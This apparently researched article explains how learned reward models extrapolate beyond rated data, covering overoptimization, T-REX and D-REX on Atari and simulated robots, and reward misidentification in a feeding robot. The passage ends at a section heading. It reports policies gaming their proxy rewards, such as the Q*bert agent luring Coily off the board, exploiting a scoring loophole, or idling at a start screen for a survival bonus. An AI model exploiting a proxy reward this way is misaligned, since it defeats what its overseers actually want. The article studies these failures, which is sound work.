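# How learned rewards behave beyond the best human-rated examples

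## What a learned reward is, and why optimization leaves the rated data

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that gives behavior a numerical score. Developers fit it to people's judgments of examples, then train a second system, the policy, to behave in ways that score highly. The policy chooses the moves in a video game, the joint movements of a simulated robot or the words of a chatbot's reply. This method suits tasks whose goal people can recognize more easily than they can write it down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of driving, where a driver trades off several aims and hardly anyone could state how much weight each one gets.

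People can rate only a limited amount of behavior, so the rated data behind a reward model (demonstrations, rankings or comparisons) cover a limited range. A policy trained for a high score tends to leave that range, and the reward model then has to extrapolate, or score behavior unlike anything in its training data. If the scores still track the true reward, meaning what the raters want, the policy can become better than every example. Otherwise, further training can raise the learned score (the proxy reward) while the true reward falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured how it progresses in language models.

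### From demonstrations to comparisons

The older way to learn a reward starts from demonstrations. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Abbeel and Ng treated the expert as someone trying to maximize a weighted sum of known features, so learning the reward meant finding the weights. Ng and Russell had already identified the main difficulty, which they called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions makes the same behavior optimal, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviors equally good. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that favors the reward under which the observed policy is most clearly better than the alternatives.

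Learning from demonstrations also ties the reward to the demonstrator's skill. If a method looks for a reward under which the demonstrator appears nearly optimal, a clumsy demonstrator will lead it to a reward for clumsiness. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning from ranked demonstrations instead. A single pair of unequal rank rules out the all-zero reward, and even a ranking of poor attempts gives information about the direction of improvement.

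Comparisons of this kind are now the usual raw material. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which they preferred. To turn the answers into scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two pieces of behavior, then

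P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the one the rater prefers. A reward gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring item's chance to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference in points between two players predicting who wins. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice.

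The formula depends only on the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a score of 7 means nothing until someone chooses a zero point. For instance, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) shifted their scores in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* so that human-written summaries averaged zero. The formula also underestimates how often raters make mistakes when the gap is very large. At a gap of 5, it predicts a 0.7% chance that the rater picks the lower-scoring clip, but people make mistakes more often than that even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted chance of either choice at 95%.

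In a language model, the prompt takes the place of the situation and the response takes the place of the action. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a common way to build the reward, in which developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with a "head" that produces one number. The model condenses the prompt and response into a list of features (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA), and in the simplest version the head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The score is therefore linear in the features, but the features depend on the text in very complicated ways.

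### How optimization favors the highest scores

With a reward model in hand, developers usually start from a policy that already behaves reasonably, the reference policy, and push it toward higher scores. To keep it from drifting too far they subtract a penalty:

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy.

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. For example, a policy that redraws from the reference policy until it gets a response in a chosen set, succeeding on average once in 22,000 draws, is about 10 nats away. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the KL penalty serves to encourage variety and to keep the policy from producing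 outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on.

This objective has an exact solution, given in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The exponential can make a rare, high-scoring response common. Suppose the reference policy writes an odd response, scored 5, once in 10,000 times, and an ordinary one, scored 0, the rest of the time. With β = 1, the optimized policy writes the odd response 1.5% of the time. With β = 0.5, it does so 69% of the time. These percentages are the same whether or not the odd response deserves its 5. As β shrinks toward zero, all the probability moves to the top score.

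Best-of-n sampling is simpler and requires no further training. The reference policy produces n responses to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If τ is a response's rank as a fraction, with 1 at the top, the chance that all n responses rank at or below τ is τⁿ. For any τ below 1, this chance quickly becomes tiny as n grows. The usual formula for the resulting divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n−1)/n.

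| Responses drawn (n) | Divergence by the formula, in nats | Chance that the chosen response is among the reference policy's top 1% by score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | over 99.9% |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close only when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. In their counterexample, a policy outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is higher for 1. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula should be fairly accurate for long free-form text at moderate n, but it overstates how far the policy has moved when a prompt has one very likely answer.

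Best-of-n also limits how much more likely any response can become. It selects from n samples drawn from the reference policy, so it makes no response more than n times as likely as before. In the example above, the penalized policy with β = 0.5 makes the odd response almost 7,000 times as likely. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the reference policy before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

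### What "more extreme" can mean

A response can go beyond the rated examples by being better than the best of them, as measured by the true reward. It can also exceed them in some measurable feature, such as the length of a text or the speed of a robot. Or it can be rare, meaning that the reference policy would hardly ever produce it. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but any of them can occur without the others.

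A string of random letters is extremely improbable under any language model, yet it may be of ordinary length, and it is worthless as an answer. Stiennon and colleagues note that beam search, a procedure that looks for highly probable text, can lead to repetition, so a reply can be very long without being improbable. If every rated answer to an arithmetic question were wrong, a short correct answer would be better than all of them, even if the reference policy gave that answer half the time.

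In the summarization experiment, quality and length rose partly together. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens (word pieces), and asked for summaries under 48 tokens. Raters preferred the summaries of their smaller policy, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The policies had also learned to write longer summaries within the limit. Controlling for length reduced the preference for their summaries by about five percentage points, but the larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of comparisons, so most of the advantage over the human summaries did not come from length.

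The KL divergence measures only how unusual a policy's outputs are relative to the reference policy. A tight penalty can therefore prevent a policy from improving in an unusual way, but still allow it to move far along a feature through steps that are likely under the reference policy.

### Why the ratings leave the outside open

Suppose answers vary only in their amount of detail, x, and raters have compared answers with x between 0 and 1, always preferring more detail. The reward functions x and 2x − x² both fit every comparison, because both increase over that range. But at x = 3, the first gives 3 and the second gives −3.

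The ambiguity does no harm while the policy stays between 0 and 1, because both functions put the best answer at x = 1. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make the general point that it doesn't matter if many rewards fit the data, as long as they all lead to the same policy. Once the policy can reach x = 3, the two functions lead to different policies, because optimizing the first pushes x up indefinitely and optimizing the second stops at x = 1.

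More error-free comparisons would not help, since the two functions agree on every pair. Comparisons from raters who make mistakes would help if the errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula. These raters would prefer x = 1 to x = 0.5 in 62% of cases under the first function and in 56% under the second, so enough repeated ratings would reveal which function is right. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while comparisons with this form of noise also reveal the size of the gaps between them. The result assumes unlimited data and raters whose errors follow the formula.

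Even knowing the gaps exactly doesn't determine the reward beyond the rated data. A function equal to x up to 1 and to 2 − x after that matches the first function everywhere anyone has rated, but gives −1 at x = 3. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons of complete courses of behavior don't constrain the reward on transitions that no such course can reach. They conclude that if a policy later works in an environment with very different reachable states, the learned reward there will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some functions to others. They also show that smaller differences between environments can be enough. When the reward depends on which state follows an action, several common kinds of data leave it essentially unconstrained wherever the same action has different consequences, as it may when a robot moves from a simulator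 to a real room.

### How neural networks fill the gap

A reward model's inductive bias comes from its network and training, and two lines of research describe that bias rather differently.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied feedforward networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. They found that the output of such a network along any ray from the origin soon becomes a straight line once the ray leaves the training data. They proved this for two-layer networks in the idealized limit of infinite width, where deviations from the line shrink in inverse proportion to distance. They saw the same behavior in experiments with networks of various depths and widths. Straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range had an R² above 0.99.

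A reward model that behaved like this would continue whatever trend it had at the edge of the rated data. If raters preferred faster robots throughout the rated range, the score would keep rising with speed, which is correct only if robots don't start to fall over at higher speeds. A network fitted closely to 2x − x² between 0 and 1 would continue at roughly its slope at x = 1, which is about zero, so it would score x = 3 near 1 when the true value is −3. Extrapolation can fail even when the true reward is linear. Xu and colleagues showed that networks extrapolate a linear function correctly when the training data extend in all directions, and much less well when some features never vary or take only one sign. Ratings can easily have such gaps, for example if raters never saw a long answer that was also wrong.

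A network's output does not always continue in a straight line far from its training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyzes infinitely wide networks with layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard size. A single such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded, however far the input lies from the data. In small experiments on one-dimensional curves, networks with layer normalization leveled off, while those without it continued the local trend. The guarantee depends on training by gradient descent, since other settings of the weights can fit the data just as well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs. Even a bounded reward model can lead the policy away from the rated data, because optimization favors higher scores and the reward may level off above the score of every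 rated example.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that deep networks' predictions moved toward a constant as inputs became less like the training data. This held across eight image and text datasets, with changes that included noise, rotation, a different artistic style and a different set of authors. The constant was often close to the best single prediction a network could make without using the input. Their explanation is that unfamiliar inputs produce internal signals that align poorly with the network's weights and shrink from layer to layer, until terms that don't depend on the input dominate the output.

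One of their experiments used learned rewards directly. A network predicted the reward for naming the object in an image: 1 for the right class out of ten, −4 for a wrong one, and 0 for declining to answer. Its best constant guess was −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. As the images became noisier, the predictions moved toward those values, and a policy that chose the option with the highest predicted reward declined more often. A reward model with this property would be cautious by default, because it would give strange behavior a middling score and familiar good behavior a higher one.

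There are two reasons to doubt that this protection carries over to a policy under optimization. The first is that the reward model is trained on comparisons, and Kang and colleagues did not test networks trained that way. A model that ignores its input gives both responses in a pair the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance that either is preferred, whatever the score is. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore does not determine how that constant score compares with the scores of familiar responses.

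The second is in their own list of exceptions. When they used the network's gradients to find changes to images of digits that would mislead it, the predictions moved away from the constant and the internal signals grew stronger. Policy optimization is less precise, but it also selects inputs by their effect on the network's output, whereas noise and rotation do not. The other exception arose without any search for misleading inputs. A network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces gave higher ages as the experimenters added speckled noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A reward model that had learned to treat length as thoroughness would make the same kind of error, and training against it would reward the policy for adding sentences.

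## Atari and simulated robots: rewards learned from poor play that led to better play

Extrapolation can also succeed, and the clearest early examples come from video games and simulated robots. These settings have an exact true reward, such as the game score, so experimenters can hide it during training and check the result against it afterwards. Brown and colleagues did this with T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), their method for learning a reward from ranked demonstrations. In the Atari game Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 points, while a policy trained on the learned reward averaged 221.

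### Why imitation stops at the demonstrator's level

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioral cloning, which trains a network to choose the action the demonstrator chose in each state, so it copies the demonstrator's mistakes too. Inverse reinforcement learning has a similar limit, since the usual methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal. If every demonstration shows a robot crawling, these methods rule out a reward that is much higher for walking, even if the operator wanted the robot to walk.

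Some versions allow for random errors by the demonstrator. According to *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020), they can cope with slightly flawed demonstrations but generally cannot produce a policy much better than the one demonstrated.

T-REX needs only a ranking of demonstrations from worst to best, and it looks for a reward that fits the ranking. If slow crawls rank below fast crawls, a reward for forward speed fits, and it also favors speeds that no demonstration reached. A reward that peaked at the speed of the fastest crawl would fit equally well. Whether T-REX beats the demonstrator therefore depends on which reward the network learns and on whether the true reward keeps rising at higher speeds.

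### Fitting a reward to a ranking

The T-REX network assigns a reward to each state, which in the Atari experiments is a stack of four consecutive screen images. The predicted return of a clip of play is the sum of its states' rewards. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with predicted returns as the scores and the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as the preferred one.

Small differences per state matter because the loss works on sums. If the states in the better clip earn 0.02 more on average over 50 states, the returns differ by 1 and the predicted chance that the clip is better is 73%. A difference of 0.1 per state raises it to 99.3%. The ranking doesn't show which moment made one demonstration better, so the network has to find features that are more common in the higher-ranked ones.

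Twelve demonstrations form only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. Brown and colleagues therefore cut the demonstrations into short clips and gave each clip the rank of the demonstration it came from. They drew 6,000 pairs of clips of 50 to 100 observations for most Atari games, and 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips for the robots. Some of the labels are wrong, because a good game can include stretches of poor play.

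The Atari experiments required that the clip from the better demonstration start no earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with a late stage of a bad one, but it also favors rewards that rise as the game goes on. For Enduro, a racing game, training on short clips produced policies that scored no points, so the experiments compared whole games instead and kept only every third to sixth frame. The score and the number of remaining lives were masked on the screen so that the network could not use them to tell which clip was better.

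The reward networks' raw outputs needed rescaling before a policy could train on them. For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained five networks on different random pairs, divided each network's output by its standard deviation and averaged the results, which hides any disagreement among the five. They also kept the simulator's usual penalty on joint forces, after checking that this penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

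The Atari experiments used one network and passed its output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. This limits the reward for any single unusual state, but it also gives every time step a positive reward, which the ranking doesn't support. Because the two clips in a pair had the same length, adding a constant to the reward of every state would not have changed any predicted probability. But when a game ends as soon as the player runs out of lives, a positive constant acts as a bonus for staying alive.

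### The scores

Brown and colleagues took their demonstrations from a policy that was still learning. They trained it on the true score with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm), saved it at intervals, and recorded one playthrough from each of 12 saved versions. They ranked the playthroughs by true score, fitted a reward to the ranking, and trained a new policy on that reward for 50 million frames. The new policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four.

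They then repeated the experiment with rankings from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers watched pairs of the same demonstrations and picked the better one. Each pair received six answers, and the most common answer became the label. Pairs were discarded if the answers tied or the most common one was "Not Sure".

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with the true ranking | Accuracy of the workers' labels | T-REX with the workers' labels |
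|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 63.0% | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 88.1% | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 58.6% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 77.6% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 79.6% | −13.0 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 75.9% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 80.4% | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 84.7% | 1,005.3 |

The workers' labels were between 63% and 88% accurate in seven games and worse in Enduro, but the policies still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight. Label accuracy was a poor predictor of performance. The Beam Rider policy did as well with 63% accurate labels as with the true ranking, while the Pong policy did much worse with labels that were 80% accurate. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, Brown and colleagues randomly swapped adjacent demonstrations in the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors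 in up to about 15% of pairs.

Each T-REX score in the table is the average of 30 games from the best of three training runs. Choosing the best run requires the true score, which a developer who needs a learned reward does not have. The table therefore shows what the method can achieve, and a single run may do worse.

The robot results, measured as distance traveled, are averages over five training runs, so they don't have this problem. Trained on the worst set of demonstrations, T-REX moved a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 in the best demonstration. The one-legged Hopper traveled 15.1 units, compared with 3.7 in its best demonstration and 15.9 when PPO was trained on the true reward. HalfCheetah stayed far below its own limit of 199. It crawled in its poorest demonstrations, and the T-REX policy crawled in much the same way, only faster. On the four-legged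 Ant, T-REX beat the best of a very poor set of demonstrations (4.9 against 1.6), but when trained on a better set it fell far short of the best one (7.3 against 54.6).

Brown and colleagues also trained T-REX on recordings of novice human players. It beat the best person in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It did worse than the best person in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms. Pac-Man (551 against 1,360). Both of these games, like Hero, require the player to find a way through a maze while pursuing several goals.

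### Where the score and the reward disagree

A policy's score is only indirect evidence about the reward it trained on. For a more direct check, Brown and colleagues compared the network's predicted return with the true score on recorded games it was not trained on, including games far better than the best demonstration. The two rose together in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They matched less closely in Pong, Q*bert and Hero, and for the Ant robot.

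In Space Invaders, the learned reward extrapolated successfully. The screen with the highest predicted reward had no aliens left and the player's protective barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared the screen. The network had apparently learned that fewer aliens are better, which in this game holds down to zero. Breakout has the same structure, with bricks in place of aliens. In such games, a network that continues the trend beyond its data will be right.

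In Pong, the learned reward favored long games without a clear winner or loser. Brown and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the poor demonstrations. The survival bonus that comes with the sigmoid would also favor long games. Pong counts as a success in the table because −2 is better than −6, but the policy still lost by two points on average.

The most misleading success was Q*bert, where the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration even though its learned reward extrapolated poorly. Brown and colleagues watched it play and found that it had learned a repeatable way to collect points by luring an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations did this. A high score therefore does not prove that the reward is accurate, because a reward that does not measure good play in general can still lead the policy to something that happens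 to earn points.

In Hero, the agent trained on the learned reward scored zero, while the average demonstration scored 6,742. The player has to blow up walls, rescue people and kill enemies. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, suggest that sections of such a long task are hard to compare, because two clips may show different subtasks, with neither clearly better. The learned reward still had some meaning, since the screen it scored lowest showed a bomb killing the player's character instead of breaking a wall. The screen it scored highest was hard to interpret, so the network may have learned what to avoid but not what to aim for.

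A good match on recorded games shows only that the learned reward is accurate on those games. A policy optimized against the reward may reach situations that the recordings don't cover, as later happened with a simulated feeding robot.

### Rankings made from noise

Ranking demonstrations takes effort, and those of similar quality are hard to put in order. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removes the human ranker. Its method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward EXtrapolation), clones the demonstrator's policy from a few unranked demonstrations, then deliberately worsens the clone's play by adding noise. At noise level ε, the clone takes a random action with probability ε and its own choice otherwise. D-REX ranks games played with less noise above games played with more, and T-REX learns a reward from that ranking.

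For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 10 demonstrations and five noise levels from 2% to 100%, with 20 games at each level. For each robot, they used one demonstration and 20 noise levels.

A short calculation shows why noise should produce the right order. Let β be the probability that the clone picks the best action in a state, and ε the probability that a random action replaces its choice. If there are many possible actions, a random one is almost never the best, so the chance of a suboptimal action is about 1 − β(1 − ε). With β = 0.6, the chance is 40% without noise, 70% at ε = 0.5 and 100% when every action is random. Over a long game, the share of suboptimal actions will be close to this chance. The calculation treats states as independent and counts all errors equally, so Brown and colleagues also measured the effect. In their games and robot tasks, average performance fell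 almost steadily as noise increased.

The ranked data in D-REX range from random play to roughly the demonstrator's level, with almost nothing better. The learned reward captures how the demonstrator's play differs from random play, and the new policy extends those differences.

It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again based on the best of three training runs. The true reward rose from 188 to 973 on HalfCheetah and from 1,168 to 2,072 on Hopper. Generative adversarial imitation learning, an ordinary imitation method, scored higher on Hopper, with 2,700.

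Because of the sigmoid, the policy in the Atari games might have been learning only to stay alive. As a control, Brown and colleagues trained policies whose only reward was 1 per time step.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward of 1 per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
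| Q*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801.0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624.0 |

D-REX did better than the control in every game except Pong, so its reward contained more than a survival bonus. Enduro and Seaquest are the most convincing cases, because a player can prolong these games indefinitely by doing nothing, and the control policies scored almost no points.

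But the control also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, even though its reward contained no information about the demonstrations. So in these three games, outscoring the demonstrator is weak evidence that a reward captured what the demonstrator was trying to do. In Q*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points, and the control scored three quarters as much as D-REX.

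The survival bonus also caused trouble during development. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward often gave a small positive amount for staying alive, and that the policy sometimes stayed at the start screen indefinitely, collecting it. They fixed this by adding four recordings of doing nothing to the bottom of each game's ranking. The fix worked because they had seen the behavior and could add data about it.

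Pong was the one clear failure. D-REX started from demonstrations that won by 3.7 points on average and produced a policy that lost by 9.5. The timing rule for clips may be part of the reason. Crowley and colleagues point out that, under this rule, the better clip in a pair never starts earlier than the worse one, so the opening of a game acts as a floor for the reward. But a player facing an opponent can end up in a worse position than at the start, and the reward should then fall below its opening level. If two noisy policies both lose, the end of the less noisy game, when the player is far behind, counts as better than the beginning of the noisier one, when the score is level.

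Crowley and colleagues tested this in a simulated game of capture-the-flag between teams of boats. The reward from D-REX fluctuated without clearly following gains and losses. Their own method, SPLASH, compares whole games, discards any pair whose noise ranking contradicts the actual result, and requires the final state of a lost game to score below an opening state. Its reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did. However, SPLASH requires the score and the winner of each game. Its reward also remains untested under optimization, because the boats that Crowley and colleagues sent out on the Charles River in Boston followed a cloned policy, not one trained on the learned reward.

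### When beating the demonstrator is guaranteed

The D-REX paper also contains a condition under which the new policy must outperform the demonstrator. It treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be anything, including the internal signals of a neural network. Future rewards count for less by a discount factor γ at each step. The new policy is certain to beat the demonstrator's average if

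demonstrator's shortfall > feature gap + 2 × maximum reward error / (1 − γ).

The shortfall is the difference in true return between the best possible policy and the demonstrator. The feature gap is the largest difference between the new policy and the best possible policy in the discounted total of any single feature. The maximum reward error is the largest amount by which the learned reward is wrong in any state.

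With a discount of 0.99 and a maximum error of 0.01, the error term is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2. If the true reward is always between 0 and 1 per step, the discounted return is between 0 and 100, so the demonstrator has to fall short of the best policy by more than 2 points plus the feature gap for the guarantee to apply. With a maximum error of 0.5, the error term is 100. No demonstrator can fall short by more than that, so the guarantee never applies.

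The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which the learned reward is too high by the maximum error in every state the new policy visits and too low by the same amount in every state the best policy visits. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up these errors over time. If reinforcement learning finds a policy that truly maximizes the learned reward, the feature gap can be dropped, which leaves only the term for the maximum error. Under the learned reward, such a policy does at least as well as the best policy, so only errors in the learned reward can make it worse under the true one.

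That maximum is taken over all states, including those nobody has rated. A reward could be accurate to within 0.001 on every rated clip and still get no guarantee because it is off by 0.5 in one state that no clip contains. This strictness is justified, since an optimized policy may find that state and stay there. Ratings cannot establish such a bound because they don't determine the reward outside the rated data. The condition therefore explains how a learner can outperform its teacher, but a developer cannot use it to check in advance whether a reward is safe to optimize. A policy can also beat the demonstrator when the condition is not met, as presumably happened in Q*bert.

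### How far a ranking narrows the possibilities

Brown and colleagues also showed why a ranking gives more information about the reward than a perfect demonstration does. Suppose an expert can take three actions, each leading to a different state, and always takes the first. A reward of 1 for the first state and 0 for the other two explains this behavior, even if the second state is nearly harmless and the third is a disaster. The error doesn't matter while the first action works. If that action stops working, the learner has no basis for choosing the second over the third, which a ranking of all three would have provided.

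When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out the weights that would reverse it. In the proof, ambiguity is the volume of the weights that remain. Ranking all policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the best one, and it can leave much less. If comparisons are random and each removes about half of what is left, removing x% of the ambiguity takes log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)) comparisons, so seven are enough to remove 99%.

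This figure is too optimistic for real rankings, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that truly random comparisons are infeasible. The comparisons in D-REX resemble one another because each compares a noisier version of the same clone with a less noisy one, and a comparison that repeats an earlier one rules out few additional reward functions. If a feature never varies in the ranked data, the comparisons don't constrain its weight at all, however many pairs there are.

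Bayesian REX, a later method, handles the remaining ambiguity by keeping many rewards that fit the ranking instead of one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies the whole set of rewards that remain possible given a limit, set in advance, on how far from optimal the demonstrator may be.

### Doubts about noise and fixed rewards

Chen and colleagues tested the assumption behind D-REX. They trained policies on five Atari games and five robot tasks, then measured how performance fell as they added noise. The decline followed an S-shaped curve, which was steepest at a different noise level for each task. Fitted S-curves had an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship they derived from D-REX.

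The difference arises because D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Chen and colleagues proved that, with three noise levels, its loss places the middle return exactly halfway between the other two. Levels of 0%, 50% and 100% therefore lead to the same spacing as 0%, 1% and 100%, although 1% noise should hardly affect performance. The order is still correct, but the spacing determines how steeply the reward rises toward the demonstrator's level, and so what the network is likely to predict beyond it.

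Chen and colleagues' alternative estimates the S-curve first and then trains the reward to match its values. It also generates noisy behavior using a policy from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that learns a reward and a policy together, rather than a simple clone. Noise is already present while this policy is trained. Chen and colleagues tested each type of data with each way of fitting the reward, so they could separate the effects of the two changes. They measured success as the correlation between learned and true reward, where 1 is perfect.

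| Robot | Clone's data, D-REX loss | Clone's data, S-curve | New data, D-REX loss | New data, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

On Hopper, success depended on the data, since both ways of fitting the reward failed with the clone's data and worked with the new data. On Ant, the S-curve made a large difference, but only with the new data.

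The D-REX policies in this study still beat the best demonstration on all three robots. Their true rewards were 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185, compared with 1,085, 1,253 and 1,202 for the best demonstrations. The new method reached 2,853, 3,298 and 3,944. For each method, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, which again requires knowing the true reward. They also taught a real robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis. The arm succeeded on 75% of its strokes, and those strokes were on average 32% faster than the five human demonstrations.

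Crowley and colleagues object that assuming an S-curve may bias the estimated returns. They also object that the adversarial step takes a lot of computation and tends to work badly on complex inputs such as Atari screens.

T-REX and D-REX also learn the reward once and then optimize a policy against it, and better rankings would not change that. Newer work still uses this approach. *TROFI* (2025) fits a reward to some ranked trajectories with the T-REX loss and uses it to label a larger set of recorded behavior. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) does something similar to improve existing language-model agents. Both then train the policy on the recorded data.

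In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticize both parts of the approach. They argue that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains, and that a fixed reward becomes unreliable when the policy reaches states missing from the demonstrations. Their method scores each action by how likely it is to come from an optimal policy. It keeps updating the scoring network while the policy learns, using the policy's own behavior as an example of poor behavior.

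The tests on simulated robots used data from six demonstrators of unknown skill. In the harder setting, only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from a fully trained policy. On Ant, the method reached a reward of 5,932, compared with 6,766 for the fully trained policy. No competing method without extra information exceeded 1,500.

Updating the scorer created a new problem once the policy became good. The scorer was still being trained to rate the policy's behavior as poor, and the resulting errors spread to the labels on the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues therefore stop relabeling the demonstrations when the labels stabilize. Without this stopping rule, the reward on Ant fell from 5,932 to 1,018.

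These results are not conclusive evidence against a fixed reward. The experiments did not include T-REX or D-REX, which had to score behavior that was better than anything in their data. The data in these experiments contained optimal actions from the start, so the task was to find good behavior among bad.

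## A feeding robot: a reward that passed its tests and failed when optimized

A learned reward can fail even when the rated data include expert behavior. In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models that picked the better of two new robot motions more than 92% of the time, but policies optimized against those models did far worse than policies trained on the true reward. The conference version, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), calls this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward agrees with the ratings but depends on the wrong features of the behavior, or on the right features in the wrong way.

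### Three tasks with a known true reward

All three tasks ran in simulation. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm carries pieces of food on a spoon to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm scratches a particular spot on the person's arm. Each task has a formula for the true reward. Reacher's is the negative distance to the target minus a penalty for large motor commands. Feeding's formula combines the distance between spoon and mouth with terms for effort, food eaten or spilled, and the person's comfort.

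Tien and colleagues took the rated motions from a policy trained on the true reward. As in D-REX, they made the policy worse by having it act randomly from 0% to 100% of the time, in steps of 20 percentage points. They paired each of 324 motions with every other, for 52,326 comparisons, and labeled each pair by the true reward. Smaller datasets used 40 motions (780 pairs) and 120 motions (7,140 pairs). They then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million iterations and averaged the results over three random seeds.

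The reward model was trained under favorable conditions. Its labels contained no errors, and its inputs included everything needed to work out the true reward. The data ranged from random movement to expert performance, so the new policy only had to match the best-rated motions, whereas T-REX had to outperform the best examples in its own data.

### How the spoon ended up behind the head

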